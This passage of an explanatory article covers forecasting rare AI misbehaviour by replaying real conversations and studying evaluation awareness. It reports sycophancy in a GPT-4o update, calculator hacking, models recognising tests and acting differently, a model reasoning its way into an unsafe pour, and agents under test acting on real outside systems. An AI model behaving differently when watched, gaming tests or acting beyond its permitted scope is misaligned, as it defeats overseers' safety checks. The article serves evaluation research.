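Replay might well have caught the GPT-4o update, because the change in behaviour was large and affected ordinary conversations, but someone would still have needed to recognise sycophancy in the replies. The researchers also use an automated audit to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed. The audit would have found calculator hacking before release, though this is only one example, and the behaviour was fairly common.

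Replaying a million conversations will probably still miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million. OpenAI considers traditional tests better for rare but severe risks. A developer could combine the methods by calculating elicitation probabilities for replayed conversations and extrapolating the tail of their distribution, which would at least start from realistic queries.

Outside testers usually can't get private conversations. When Williams and colleagues replayed conversations from the public WildChat dataset instead, the typical forecast was off by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 when they used recent OpenAI data. That is surprisingly good for data from 2023 and 2024, but it may not hold for other companies' models.

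### Models that recognise tests

Even perfectly realistic queries give a misleading forecast if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. Suppose this makes every elicitation probability in the earlier example a tenth of its value in real use. The correct forecast for the riskiest of 100,000 queries would then be about 8% rather than 1.7%.

Current models can recognise most standard tests when asked. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or real use. It labelled as tests 98.9% to 100% of the records from each group of standard tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. In its reasoning, it mainly cited obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

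This measures what the model can do when asked, but as *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out, it doesn't reveal whether the model recognised the test while answering. Researchers can also search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, although a model could recognise a test without writing it down. GPT-5.2 made such remarks in 27% of tests for scheming (secretly pursuing its own aims), but in only 0.018% of real conversations.

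*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) therefore distinguishes between a model recognising a test, saying so, and acting on that recognition. The dispute is about how a model acts on it.

*SayDo* (2026) tests models on hazardous tasks in chat and in simulated robot control. Where the reasoning was visible, models suspected a test in 19% of single-turn episodes and 6% of longer ones in which they controlled the robot step by step. Most of these suspicions came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of its other episodes.

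That gap doesn't prove that suspicion made the model safer, because an obvious hazard could make a model both more suspicious and more likely to refuse. Suppose the model acts unsafely on 19% of obvious hazards and 44% of subtle ones, and suspicion has no effect. If obvious hazards make up 80% of the suspicious episodes and 20% of the rest, the unsafe rates would be exactly 24% for suspicious episodes and 39% for the rest. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) declines to draw causal conclusions from its own comparison for a similar reason.

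Experiments that change a model's reasoning or internal state are better evidence, but their results conflict. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff inserted text into the reasoning of open-weight models and found that remarks about being tested had limited effect on the models' behaviour. The same review describes a 2025 experiment in which reasoning about being tested reduced covert rule-breaking. Bharadwaj describes a study by Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute that concluded that remarks about being tested inflate measured safety and are becoming more common in newer open-weight models.

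In another experiment, described in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, researchers suppressed internal features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that respond to fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. This suggests that recognising a test makes the model behave better, although suppressing those features might also have made it less wary of suspicious requests in general.

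Recognising that they are being tested probably changes how some models behave in some tests, and not always for the better. In one *SayDo* episode, the model reasoned that refusing might be the correct response in a simulated test, then concluded that the testers probably wanted it to pour a liquid as instructed, and poured it. Developers therefore can't correct a forecast with one standard adjustment, and need to check whether each model behaves differently in tests it doesn't recognise.

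### Tests on live systems

Realistic tests are more dangerous when the model is an agent that can edit files or send network requests. Williams and colleagues warn that letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to forecast. In 2026, AI agents under test did act on real outside systems.

For coding agents, Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools' responses. They used about 120,000 past sessions by OpenAI employees and gave the imitator the original session, a copy of the code from that time, examples of earlier tool responses and read-only access to network services. A second model then tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time when the imitator lacked these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had them, where random guessing would give 50%. The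 original session is a less useful guide when the new model takes a very different approach from the old one, which is also when a developer has most to learn from the test.
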